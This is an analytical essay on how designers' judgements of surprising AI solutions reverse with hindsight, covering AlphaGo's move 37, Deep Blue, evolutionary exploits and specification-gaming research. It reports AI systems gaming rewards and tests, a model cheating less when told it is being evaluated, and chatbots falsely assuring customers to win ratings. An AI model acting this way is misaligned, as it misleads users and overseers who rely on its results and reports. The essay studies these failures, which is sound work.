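# Hindsight shifts in designer approval of surprising AI solutions

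## What designer approval is and when it can be given

AI systems sometimes solve a task in a way that surprises the people who set it. Some of these solutions look like mistakes at first and win admiration later. The best-known example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Other solutions win praise for a high score until somebody looks at how the system earned it. A reversal is a change of verdict on the same solution, in either direction. Reversals are awkward because the later verdict isn't automatically better, so people have to decide which one to believe.

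The designer of a task is the person or team that set it and chose its objective. Designer approval is their judgement that a solution is acceptable for the task they meant to set. During training, approval can serve as the reward, so the system learns to do more of what its judges liked. After training, approval determines whether an engineer builds the design or a company ships the code. Designers often delegate the judging, for example to a hired rater or a second AI model. Whoever does the judging, designer or not, is usually called the overseer.

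### The objective and the intention behind it

Designers can't give a machine their intention directly, so they write down something it can compute and hope that it comes close. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, such as a robot that carries a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or leaving the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. People can inspect only the design specification and the robot's behaviour. The ideal is in the designer's head, and probably not all of it is even there, since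 designers don't think in advance of everything the robot might encounter, such as a cat.

The standard example of the gap comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, and its reward was the game's score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get none directly for completing the course, but the researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

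Someone who saw only the score would have approved of this agent, since scoring a fifth higher than human players in a racing game looks like good racing. They would have withdrawn their approval after watching half a minute of video.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and most later work starts from this definition. Such a solution is an exploit, and "reward hacking" is the same behaviour in a system that learns from reward. Krakovna and colleagues add that whether an exploit is a problem depends on the designer's aim. A researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score has no reason to mind if it finds a loophole, and may even take this as a sign that the algorithm is good, but someone who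 wants a boat to finish a race would object. OpenAI's case is between the two, because CoastRunners was part of an internal benchmark for learning systems, and the researchers had wanted that benchmark to measure racing.

Krakovna and colleagues place exploits at one end of a spectrum. At the other end, the specification is right and the agent finds an ingenious new solution that the designer welcomes. They concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two. Looking at how the system reached its answer doesn't help much either, because the same optimisation process drives both breakthroughs and exploits, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour. The distinction therefore has to come from what the designer wanted.

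Current models still do this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every frontier model tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of eight settings, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models. For the newest models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Low rates may understate cheating, though. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark.

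### "If they understood"

A second definition adds a condition to the 2020 one. In *MONA*, a paper on a training method that rewards an agent only for steps an overseer approves in advance, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write that an agent hacks its reward when it scores highly "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood". They cite Krakovna and colleagues for this, but the 2020 definition doesn't include the condition "if they understood". The condition is important because it makes the definition depend on what the designer would want if they understood what the agent did.

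Without the phrase "if they understood", an exploit would be any high-scoring solution that the designer doesn't want. That definition would miss every hack the designer hasn't noticed, including the boat's when the designer sees only its score. It would also wrongly count every good idea the designer hasn't yet grasped as an exploit. The phrase makes the definition depend on what the designer would think after learning more, rather than on what they think now.

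"Understood" could mean knowing what the solution does, what will come of it, or why it works, and the phrase alone doesn't specify which. For the boat, seeing what the agent does is enough to understand the solution. In Go, a spectator can see where a stone lands and still have no idea whether the move is good. To understand it, they would need to know what follows from it many moves later, or why it works.

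Nobody can consult a fully informed designer, but people can ask the real designer again later, when that designer has learned some of the relevant facts and perhaps picked up some false beliefs. The later answer is evidence of what a fully informed designer would say, and it is good evidence if the designer reached it by learning how the solution works. If a lucky result or a flattering story swayed the designer, the later answer may be further from the informed verdict than their first reaction was.

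On this reading, a designer who correctly reverses a judgment discovers something that was already true, just as the boat's behavior was an exploit before anyone watched the video.

Researchers who measure cheating tend to avoid later judgements. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted a run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". These constraints exist before the model starts, so a grader can apply them without asking anyone to reconsider. However, a clever solution outside them counts as cheating even if the task's designer would be delighted with it. That seems reasonable for comparing models, but it is less suitable for judging surprising solutions, because what the designer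 expected is in doubt.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues encounter a version of this. Their working definition covers high-scoring actions that developers or users did not intend, while their introduction uses the word "undesired". The researchers built the loopholes in their eight settings themselves, so the unintended behaviour and the undesired behaviour are the same there. A real surprise can be unintended without being undesired, since a designer can be very glad of something they never had in mind.

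### Before the outcome, after it, and after an explanation

An overseer gives foresight approval when they judge an action by what they expect it to lead to, before its result is known. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could use prediction markets or even entire research projects to form this expectation, so long as they don't use the actual outcome of the agent's action.

An overseer gives hindsight approval after seeing an outcome, which may be simulated. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned shopping chatbots either on ratings that the customer gives right after the conversation or on ratings given after a simulation of the purchase and its outcome. In one of their examples, a customer requires 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings assures the customer that two of the products have it, when neither does. A customer who believes this will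 be pleased with the service until they receive the product.

The same thing happened on average. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the customer's requirement, at 0 if the customer bought nothing, and at up to 1 if the product met the requirement, depending on how close the price was to the cheapest suitable option. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose steadily while this measure of real benefit fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. A language model played the customers in these training runs, not human shoppers, but the results still show how far approval before the outcome can differ from approval after it when the system being judged also supplies the information.

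Post-explanation approval is approval given after someone, or the AI system itself, has explained why the solution works. The explanation can come before or after the result is known. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to argue for its action before the overseer gives foresight approval, though they warn that this can make a single bad action with a high reward more likely. An engineer can explain a design that has already been running for a year. A designer may also see the result without an explanation, or get both at once, in which case it is hard to tell whether the explanation or the success persuaded them to approve.

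### What can change between one verdict and the next

If a designer rejects a solution on Monday and accepts the same solution on Friday, or the reverse, something about the designer must have changed. The change could be in what they believe the solution does, how well they expect it to turn out, or what they want.

A hospital manager might approve of a scheduling program because it cuts the average wait, then withdraw that approval when a nurse points out that it cancels the appointments of whoever has waited longest. In this case, the manager's belief about what the solution does has changed.

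Expectations can change while that belief stays the same. For example, an engineer who knows exactly how a new propeller works might expect it to crack within a month, then change her mind when it is still sound after a year.

What someone wants can also change without either of these. Suppose a client asks for the floor plan with the most bedrooms and gets one with no living room. The client sees at once what it would be like to live there and hates it, but a month later has come to prefer it.

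Liang and colleagues have a notation that helps to see what hindsight can and can't correct. They write a person's utility as a discounted sum of rewards over time,

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the person does, γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight, and θ stands for the person's preferences. EU is the expected value of that sum from a given starting point. The person's foresight value is then

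E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the person's own belief b(s | z)

where z is the person's state of mind after dealing with the AI system. Since b depends on z, the system can raise the foresight value just by giving the person a rosier belief. The hindsight value is the same expression, except that s comes from a model of the world that the designer of the training can keep separate from anything the system told the person.

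The preferences θ are identical in both expressions, so in this framework hindsight can correct a mistaken belief but can't change a taste, and the living room case doesn't arise. Liang and colleagues also treat all uncertainty about the future as uncertainty about the present state of the world, which removes the distinction between the hospital case and the propeller case. This is harmless for shopping, because a customer who knew that the screen wasn't 8K would know that the purchase was a bad one. The assumption suits design less well when the designer knows exactly how a solution works but can't predict its results.

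The distinction matters because how a later verdict should be treated depends on what changed it. The hospital manager has learned a fact about the program, so as long as the nurse is right, the new verdict should replace the old one. This is the clearest case of what "if they understood" requires. The engineer has also learned something, but it is only that one propeller went a year without a crack, which can happen by luck even with a poor design. How far the engineer should revise the verdict depends on how well one success predicts the next.

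The client's case is hard because Farquhar and colleagues refer to what the designer "would not want" without saying whether they mean what the designer wanted when setting the task or what the designer wants now. The plan is an exploit that the client has grown to like if the original wants count, but a legitimate solution to a badly phrased request if the current ones do. There is some reason to favor the current wants, because people, including designers who write down objectives, often find out what they were after only when they see it.

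But if the designer's current preferences always decide whether a solution is legitimate, a system can make an exploit legitimate by changing those preferences instead of doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues raise this worry with a hypothetical traffic management system. It could give drivers useful directions to where they want to go, or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Either way, the drivers end up satisfied and the system gets a high reward, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear line between the two approaches.

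## Go and chess moves whose reputation reversed

AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and none of its moves could change that. Anyone who changed their mind about a move was changing a belief about the move, so the worry about systems that reshape what people want doesn't apply. This makes move 37 a fairly straightforward case to start with, although the usual account conflates what several people thought at different times.

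### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first game and played black in the second, on 10 March. When Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side towards the centre.

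A shoulder hit presses the opponent towards the edge of the board. The opponent gets territory there, and the player who made the hit gets influence over the middle. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind, who was in Seoul for the match, recalls that players learn very young to make this exchange only on the third or fourth line. On the fifth line it seems to give up too much territory, because the opponent can build along the fourth and keep the three lines beneath it, which hold 192 of the board's 361 points.

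Michael Redmond, an American professional of the top rank (9-dan) commentating in English, thought that somebody had transmitted the wrong move (Regan 2016, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*). Regan, a computer scientist who also studies chess statistics, admits to a similar reaction, having first taken the stone for a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side. It was reasonable to suspect a slip, because Aja Huang of DeepMind was placing AlphaGo's stones by hand. Silver remembers players wondering whether Huang had made a mistake. Google Arts & Culture describes a match commentator calling the move "original" while double-checking his screens for an error.

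Some professionals may have been harsher. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that emeraldemon opened for the game, one poster had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move, apparently this one. Another poster thought that Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, would have approved, because he had played such moves himself, as high as the sixth line. So the idea may have had some human precedent, even if most experts had learnt to reject it.

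All these people could see the position and knew that AlphaGo had beaten Lee the day before. They didn't know who would win this game, and nobody had explained the move to them. Lee took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply and was away from the board for part of that time.

DeepMind's own staff could not judge the move much better. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, watched from the London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo well, was explaining the games. Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback, paused, and said that he wouldn't expect to see the move in a human game. The people in the room then spent "the next hour or two" unsure how the game would go, discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

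Unlike the commentators, the team could see AlphaGo's running estimate of its chance of winning. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said after the game that this estimate had been high from about the midway point, when the professionals still couldn't tell who was ahead. But the estimate was the program's own evaluation of its play, and a similar one three days later was badly wrong.

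### After the win

Lee lost at move 211, and opinions of AlphaGo's play were favorable from then on. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, Redmond calls it "a beautiful, innovative game", though he is praising the whole opening and doesn't single out move 37. In the same entry, the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, also 9-dan, blames the defeat on mistakes Lee made near the end, when he was short of time. On the forum, a poster suggested that Gu Li and the others might have to reconsider.

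Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, is most often named as having changed his mind. Quartz's *It’s not a human move* reports that some observers took the move for a glitch, and quotes an unnamed grandmaster calling AlphaGo's game "so beautiful", words that other accounts usually credit to Fan. Fan later wrote DeepMind's commentaries on the match, with expert analysis from Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). Lee later said "Surely, AlphaGo is creative", a judgement Google DeepMind displays on its page about the program.

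Move 37 is weaker evidence that designers reverse their judgments than its fame suggests, because almost everyone who went from doubting the move to praising it was a player or commentator. The designers seem to have gone from uncertainty to pride, which is a smaller change, and other people's reactions partly shaped their view. Lanctot says he didn't truly grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the articles and T-shirts about it. After the game, Hassabis attributed the talk of beautiful moves to the commentators.

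The designers have praised the move more strongly over time. Silver says that it "ended up winning the game". Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. Regan wrote the day after the game that the move did not win it, and cited an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards.

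### The "1 in 10,000" figure

According to Google's report at the end of the match, the figure of 1 in 10,000 often quoted for move 37 is the chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo could estimate this because it had first learned from a large collection of human games. A member of the AlphaGo team gave the same number, 0.0001, in a discussion before the third game. People sometimes quote the figure as if it showed how brilliant the move was, and Google DeepMind's later page makes it easy to misread by leaving out the words "by a human".

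The figure doesn't measure AlphaGo's chance of winning. It is also a poor guide to a move's quality, since human players avoid thousands of terrible moves too. The same Google report gives identical odds for a move Lee played in the fourth game, and that move fails if the opponent answers correctly.

The number also depends on whose games it was estimated from. KataGo, an open-source engine much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, learned by playing against itself. Before searching any variations, a recent version gives move 37 a probability of about one in four. Players who had grown up with KataGo's games instead of human ones might not have found the move odd.

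### An opinion from a stronger engine

AlphaGo's own evaluation was said to show a steady advantage late in the game, while the human commentators thought the lead had changed hands. In March 2016, Regan asked who other than AlphaGo could now check the commentators, a difficulty that most of those celebrating ignored.

A few years later, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from the Go review service AI Sensei, analysed the game with the program KataGo. KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played move 37. This is good support for the move, because KataGo's evaluation does not depend on what AlphaGo's team or admirers said about it.

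KataGo's evaluation of the position hardly changes across move 37 and the next few moves, which weakens the case for calling the move "decisive". Lee's reply was sound, and both players had other options of about equal value. The experts who called move 37 a mistake were wrong, but those who later said it won the game were probably exaggerating.

The move may still have helped AlphaGo indirectly. Regan thought it was a blow to Lee in human terms. A player who spends 15 minutes on one reply has less time for the endgame, where Yoo thought Lee went wrong. If that is what happened, part of the move's effect came from its strangeness, and a bad move that looked equally strange might have used up as much of Lee's time.

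### Reasons, results and reputation

The later praise for move 37 could have come from the reasons for the move, from the win, or from the reputation AlphaGo gained by beating Lee. These three things came almost together, so nobody can properly separate their effects by looking at move 37 alone, though other moves help a little.

There were certainly reasons for the move. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, wrote on the day of the game that the "creative shoulder hit" made an unusual earlier sequence work, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. Regan noted that the stone had influence towards the centre and the north, and that Lee had felt obliged to defend the north instead of closing off the side. But both were writing after AlphaGo had won. The people in DeepMind's London office had an hour or two to look for reasons before they knew the result, and they ended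 up unsure.

Sometimes the reasons do seem to be enough. In *Game 5*, Fan (2016) describes a jump that AlphaGo played at move 40 of the last game. He writes that it "surpassed our imagination", but that they all agreed it was right once they had seen it. He explains that the stone loosely joined White's groups on the left and right, limited Black at the top and began to enclose the centre, all of which a strong player can check on the board. But Fan wrote this after AlphaGo had won the match, so the result may have influenced his memory of instant agreement.

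AlphaGo's online games in January 2017 are the clearest sign that winning changes players' opinion of a move. Under the name "Master", it played 60 games against leading professionals and regularly took the "3-3 point", deep in the corner, during the opening. Players usually saved that move for later. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that players at first thought the AI had lost its mind, but couldn't stop praising it after it had won all 60 games. In May the Chinese champion Ke Jie played the move against AlphaGo himself, on his fourth turn.

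Sixty wins are much better evidence than one, but they reflect the player's strength more than the move's quality. A program that strong could probably win with a slightly inferior opening. A single win is even weaker evidence about one stone out of 211, and people who know how a game ended tend to think they could have predicted the result.

AlphaGo's reputation also affected how people judged its moves, most clearly those that nobody ever established to be good. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made an odd-looking play that Google described in its log as something that looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move". Few people would have given a program the benefit of the doubt a week earlier. On the forum, one poster dismissed a corner move from the first game as not a good one. Another then worked out how it might have been preparation for a fight on the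 left side much later, which would make AlphaGo a genius, but asked, "am I reading too much into it?"

People probably changed their minds about move 37 mostly because of AlphaGo's win and reputation, and the reasons given for the move made the new opinion respectable. That opinion happened to be roughly right, but the people who formed it in March 2016 had no good way of knowing that.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

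Lee played the match's other celebrated move. He was losing the fourth game when, at move 78, he placed a white stone between two black ones in the center of the board, at L11. AlphaGo answered badly and its position collapsed. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. Gu Li reportedly called it divine.

Doubts about Lee Sedol's move 78 began the same day. In apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a strong amateur noted that two commentators, Kim Myungwan and Haylee, hadn't found a way to make the move work if Black answered correctly. The thread *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018) reports Kim's view that the move fails if Black replies at L10 instead of K10, where AlphaGo played. In a thread with the same title on another forum, a player recalled professionals saying that White could have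 made the idea work by playing G11 first. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) later found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78.

Lee's famous move was unsound, because the best reply refutes it, but it may still have been the right move to play. A poster in the 2016 thread argued that it was the best move available, as well as the most complicated and the most likely to lead AlphaGo into a mistake. This seems fair, since Lee needed a move that would work against AlphaGo, and this one did. Its first admirers were right to think it a fine practical choice, though any who thought it won by force were mistaken.

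WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reported a tweet in which Hassabis placed AlphaGo's mistake at move 79, immediately after Lee's move. The program's estimate of its chances didn't reflect the mistake until about move 87. Anyone relying on that estimate in between would have approved of a losing line of play.

Agreement between engines does not always settle a question either. Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the methods of AlphaGo's successor, reportedly also failed to find L10. Programs that learn in similar ways can miss the same moves, so a second engine is a better check when it is stronger or works differently. KataGo is stronger but still beatable. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo won two of three games against it in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, roughly one extra move at the start.

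### Deep Blue's rook move

In chess, people admired a computer's move that had no plan behind it. IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York in May 1997. Deep Blue combined a search that looks ahead through possible moves with a function that scores the positions it reaches, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes as the standard design for chess programs. Near the end of the first game, in a position that was already lost, Deep Blue made the move, a rook move with no obvious purpose, and resigned soon afterwards.

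When Kasparov and his helpers looked for the move's purpose, they found that the more natural move also lost, but much later, and concluded that the computer must have seen that far ahead. In Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, says that a bug had kept the program from settling on a move, so a fail-safe had picked one at random.

In the second game Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts soon showed he could have drawn, and he went on to lose the match. Nate Silver suggests that the rook move had made Kasparov too ready to believe that the machine could calculate everything, but this is a guess about Kasparov's state of mind. Regan estimates that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form against Deep Blue. That is consistent with Silver's guess, but ordinary nerves could also explain it.

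Kasparov, one of the best players in history, was explaining a move that the machine had chosen at random. His explanation fitted the move, and the analysis behind it may well have been correct. But an expert who assumes that a move is deep can often find a deep reason for it, so a convincing rationale found afterwards doesn't show that the move was good or that the machine chose it for that reason.

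Campbell could settle the question because Deep Blue's designers could trace what the program had done. DeepMind's team had no comparable record for move 37. They could see the probabilities and the estimated chance of winning, but those numbers don't include a reason that a person could examine.

### What players learned from the engines

Silver says that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study the new sequences as well as praising the machines' moves. Adopting a sequence shows stronger approval than calling it beautiful, because a professional who adopts a bad one will lose games.

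*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A strong engine estimated the chance of winning after each move and after the engine's own choice. The smaller the loss from the human move, the better the decision was rated. Decision quality changed little for decades, then rose clearly once superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also began to play previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became more strongly associated with good decisions than before.

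Lanctot takes the study as evidence that the programs' creative moves improved human play, and they probably did contribute. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from move 37. Within a few years of the match, professionals could train with strong engines at home, and daily correction of their mistakes probably taught them more than admiring one famous move. The study also uses an engine to judge moves, so a player who copied engine moves would score well. This is a small objection in Go, because engines beat all human players and copying them is a good way to win.

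### Why Go can settle the question

In Go, fixed rules for counting the board define exactly who wins. In the Seoul match, White also received 7.5 points for moving second, which ruled out a tie. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win legal games and could specify that goal completely, while the designers of the boat-racing agent couldn't fully specify theirs with a score. A legal move that helps to win is what DeepMind asked for, however ugly it looks, so there is very little room for an exploit. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance might have vetoed move 37, but only by misjudging how good it was.

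People also judge Go moves by standards other than winning. In the fifth game AlphaGo made an exchange that left a group of its own stones dead, and Fan writes that this was foolish from the point of view of a human looking for the best moves. When he checked the program's data, he found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. AlphaGo won that game too, and the size of the winning margin doesn't matter in Go.

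The case of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, is less clear-cut. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy programs, told Dharna and colleagues about a risky opening that one of the programs used with great success. He suspects that experienced players, himself included, would get better average results with it. He still won't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Zijlstra doesn't dispute the evidence, but he wants steady results as well as a good average, and he can't learn how to weigh the two from further games.

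With best play from both sides, Black either wins or loses from the position after move 37. Nobody can yet calculate which, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste or on how well anyone explained the move. A player who doubts the move's reputation can set up the position, have the strongest available engine play both sides repeatedly, and count the points.

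## Evolved and learned solutions first taken for errors

Go players waited years for an engine strong enough to check move 37. Engineers who distrust a surprising solution can often check it sooner, by running it again, trying it on other inputs or watching what it does. Some of the solutions they distrusted turned out to be sound, and others were broken. In a few cases, people who agreed on the facts still judged the solution differently.

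### A program with too few rules

Many of these cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which score candidate solutions with a formula called a fitness function, then copy, alter and combine the best ones to make new candidates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about results that surprised the people running the algorithms.

One contributor, Babak Hodjat, was testing a distributed computing platform called EC-Star on the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer has several data inputs and a few address inputs, and it outputs whichever data input the address selects. EC-Star evolved sets of rules for doing this, and some sets had fewer rules than the task seemed to need. The experimenters suspected an exploit and expected to find a bug in their fitness calculation, but when they tested one of these small sets on every possible input,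 it gave the right output every time.

They worked out why by reading the code. The engine evaluated the rules in a particular order, and the evolved program relied on that order, so its rules could leave things out. A bus company's fare list can do the same if people read it from the top. If under-fives travel free, under-sixteens pay half and everyone else pays in full, the rule about under-sixteens needn't mention four-year-olds.

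The team had good reason to accept the program before anyone could explain it. A multiplexer has a finite number of possible inputs (64 if it has two address lines and four data lines), and a program that handles all of them correctly is a correct multiplexer. The explanation showed that the same rules might fail in an engine that evaluated them in another order. This would matter only to someone who wanted to run the program outside EC-Star.

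Lehman and colleagues compare the program to a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the lab and depended on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. It even performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues put it among the valid solutions, which is fair if the aim was to see what evolution could do with a chip, though a manufacturer would have no use for it.

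Suspicions like those of Hodjat's team can also be correct. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator, which did have one. A large enough force overflowed the variable that stored it and was recorded as zero, so solutions that would have applied enormous force on a real carrier earned perfect scores for a gentle landing.

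Hodjat's team and Feldt each suspected a bug because their results looked too good for the difficulty of the task, and they had to check to find out whether there was one.

### A robot that walked on its elbows

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. They first used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites to build a large repertoire of gaits in simulation. MAP-Elites searches for the best solution of each kind rather than a single best solution. The team classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait in each class.

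The researchers assumed that one class would stay empty, because no robot could walk with each of its six feet touching the ground 0% of the time. MAP-Elites filled it. The video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the feet's contact with the ground at the start didn't count.

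In 2018 Lehman and colleagues listed the robot's solution among those that were unexpected but valid. In 2026 Dharna and colleagues called it an exploit, and later in the same paper listed it among examples of reward hacking. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers. The later paper gives no new facts about the robot, so it seems that no new discovery prompted the change of label.

Either label is defensible. The team measured foot contact to get a variety of gaits, and walking on elbows is different from the rest. A robot with several broken feet might need it. But someone who wanted different ways of using the legs could reasonably object that the elbow gait satisfies the measure without serving its purpose. A trial on the real robot would show whether the gait works outside the simulation, but not whether the team had wanted any kind of different gait or only different ways of using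 the legs.

Dharna and colleagues mention the robot while discussing a simulated humanoid with a similar gait. The humanoid's trial normally ends if its torso drops below a certain height. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule to see what an algorithm that rewards novel behaviour would find. They had thought the feet could not stay off the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit too, but it doesn't seem to have violated anyone's intention, since the researchers had deliberately allowed falling and had asked for anything new.

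Odd movement is easier to judge when there is a conventional solution to compare it with. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, partly to see whether evolution would produce a well-known design in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Some of their robots instead reversed into the light, and others spun towards it in loops. The spinning worked at high motor speeds, where the well-known design failed, although it looked inefficient. The spinning robots also got stuck in corners less often and coped better with small hardware differences between robots. Watson and Ficici had wanted robots that reach the light, so these results gave them good reason to approve of the spinning.

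### Ten dimensions where nine seemed the limit

In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn began using a search program to design experiments in quantum optics. Krenn had written a simulator that calculates how each piece of equipment, such as a beam splitter or a holographic plate, changes the light passing through it. The program assembled virtual pieces at random, calculated the resulting quantum state and reported the state if all the photons in it were maximally entangled. It also saved useful arrangements to use as parts in later designs.

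When two photons are entangled, their properties are linked. In Krenn's account to Dharna and colleagues, a pair with two-dimensional entanglement might be both red or both green. With three-dimensional entanglement, they could also both be blue. Krenn allowed the program two crystals that emit photon pairs, and enough resources for two pairs with three possible colours each. Any colour of the first pair could go with any colour of the second, giving 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn thought nine dimensions was an absolute limit. A week later, he found that the program had designed an experiment with ten-dimensional entanglement.

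Krenn and his PhD supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed a few days of discussion to understand how the program's design worked. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the design, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second one did, and the experiment kept both possibilities in a quantum superposition. The program had also arranged the photons' paths so that photons from one crystal appeared to have passed through both. The entanglement could therefore use variation in the photons' source as well as their colour, whereas Krenn's multiplication, though correct, had counted only colours.

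The program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s, which Krenn had not known about. According to Krenn, nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement before. He and his colleagues generalised the idea by hand and published it in 2017. They said they had only analysed what the computer had shown them.

At first Krenn's only evidence for the result was the program's output, which depended on a simulator he had written himself. Simulators sometimes produce impossible results by mistake. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search algorithm found an arrangement with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the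 algorithm found a solution that broke another law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Unlike Punch's result, Krenn's had support from outside the simulator, because Mandel had already used the underlying effect in a laboratory. The explanation also led to further work. Krenn's group counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of number sequences and found they matched a known sequence from graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them. The same numbers count the round-robin schedules for two, four, six and eight players, ignoring the order of the rounds. The group now uses graphs to design new experiments, and several other groups have observed some of the predicted effects.

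This explanation is much better than the one Kasparov's team found for Deep Blue's random rook move, because other experiments could have proved it wrong.

### High scores that didn't last

Reversals in the other direction often begin with a welcome result. NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which players explore a dungeon full of monsters and traps. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to find the Oracle, a character somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. An agent has to fight, plan and stay alive to get that far, and earlier methods often failed. Klissarov's team added a reward based on a language model's judgements of what progress in NetHack looks like, and their agents found the Oracle 40% of the time, which was unprecedented.

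The researchers then looked at what the agent was doing in these games. It stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes a character hallucinate, and while this lasts, every monster on the screen keeps changing appearance at random. Often, one eventually looked like the Oracle. The test for success checked only that the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success even though the real Oracle was several levels below.

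The new verdict was clear because the researchers wanted an agent that could travel through the dungeon, and this one hadn't left the first floor. Still, no earlier algorithm had found the trick, and Klissarov and colleagues suspect that theirs did because it explored more effectively. The 40% was therefore a sign of some ability, though not the one the task was supposed to measure.

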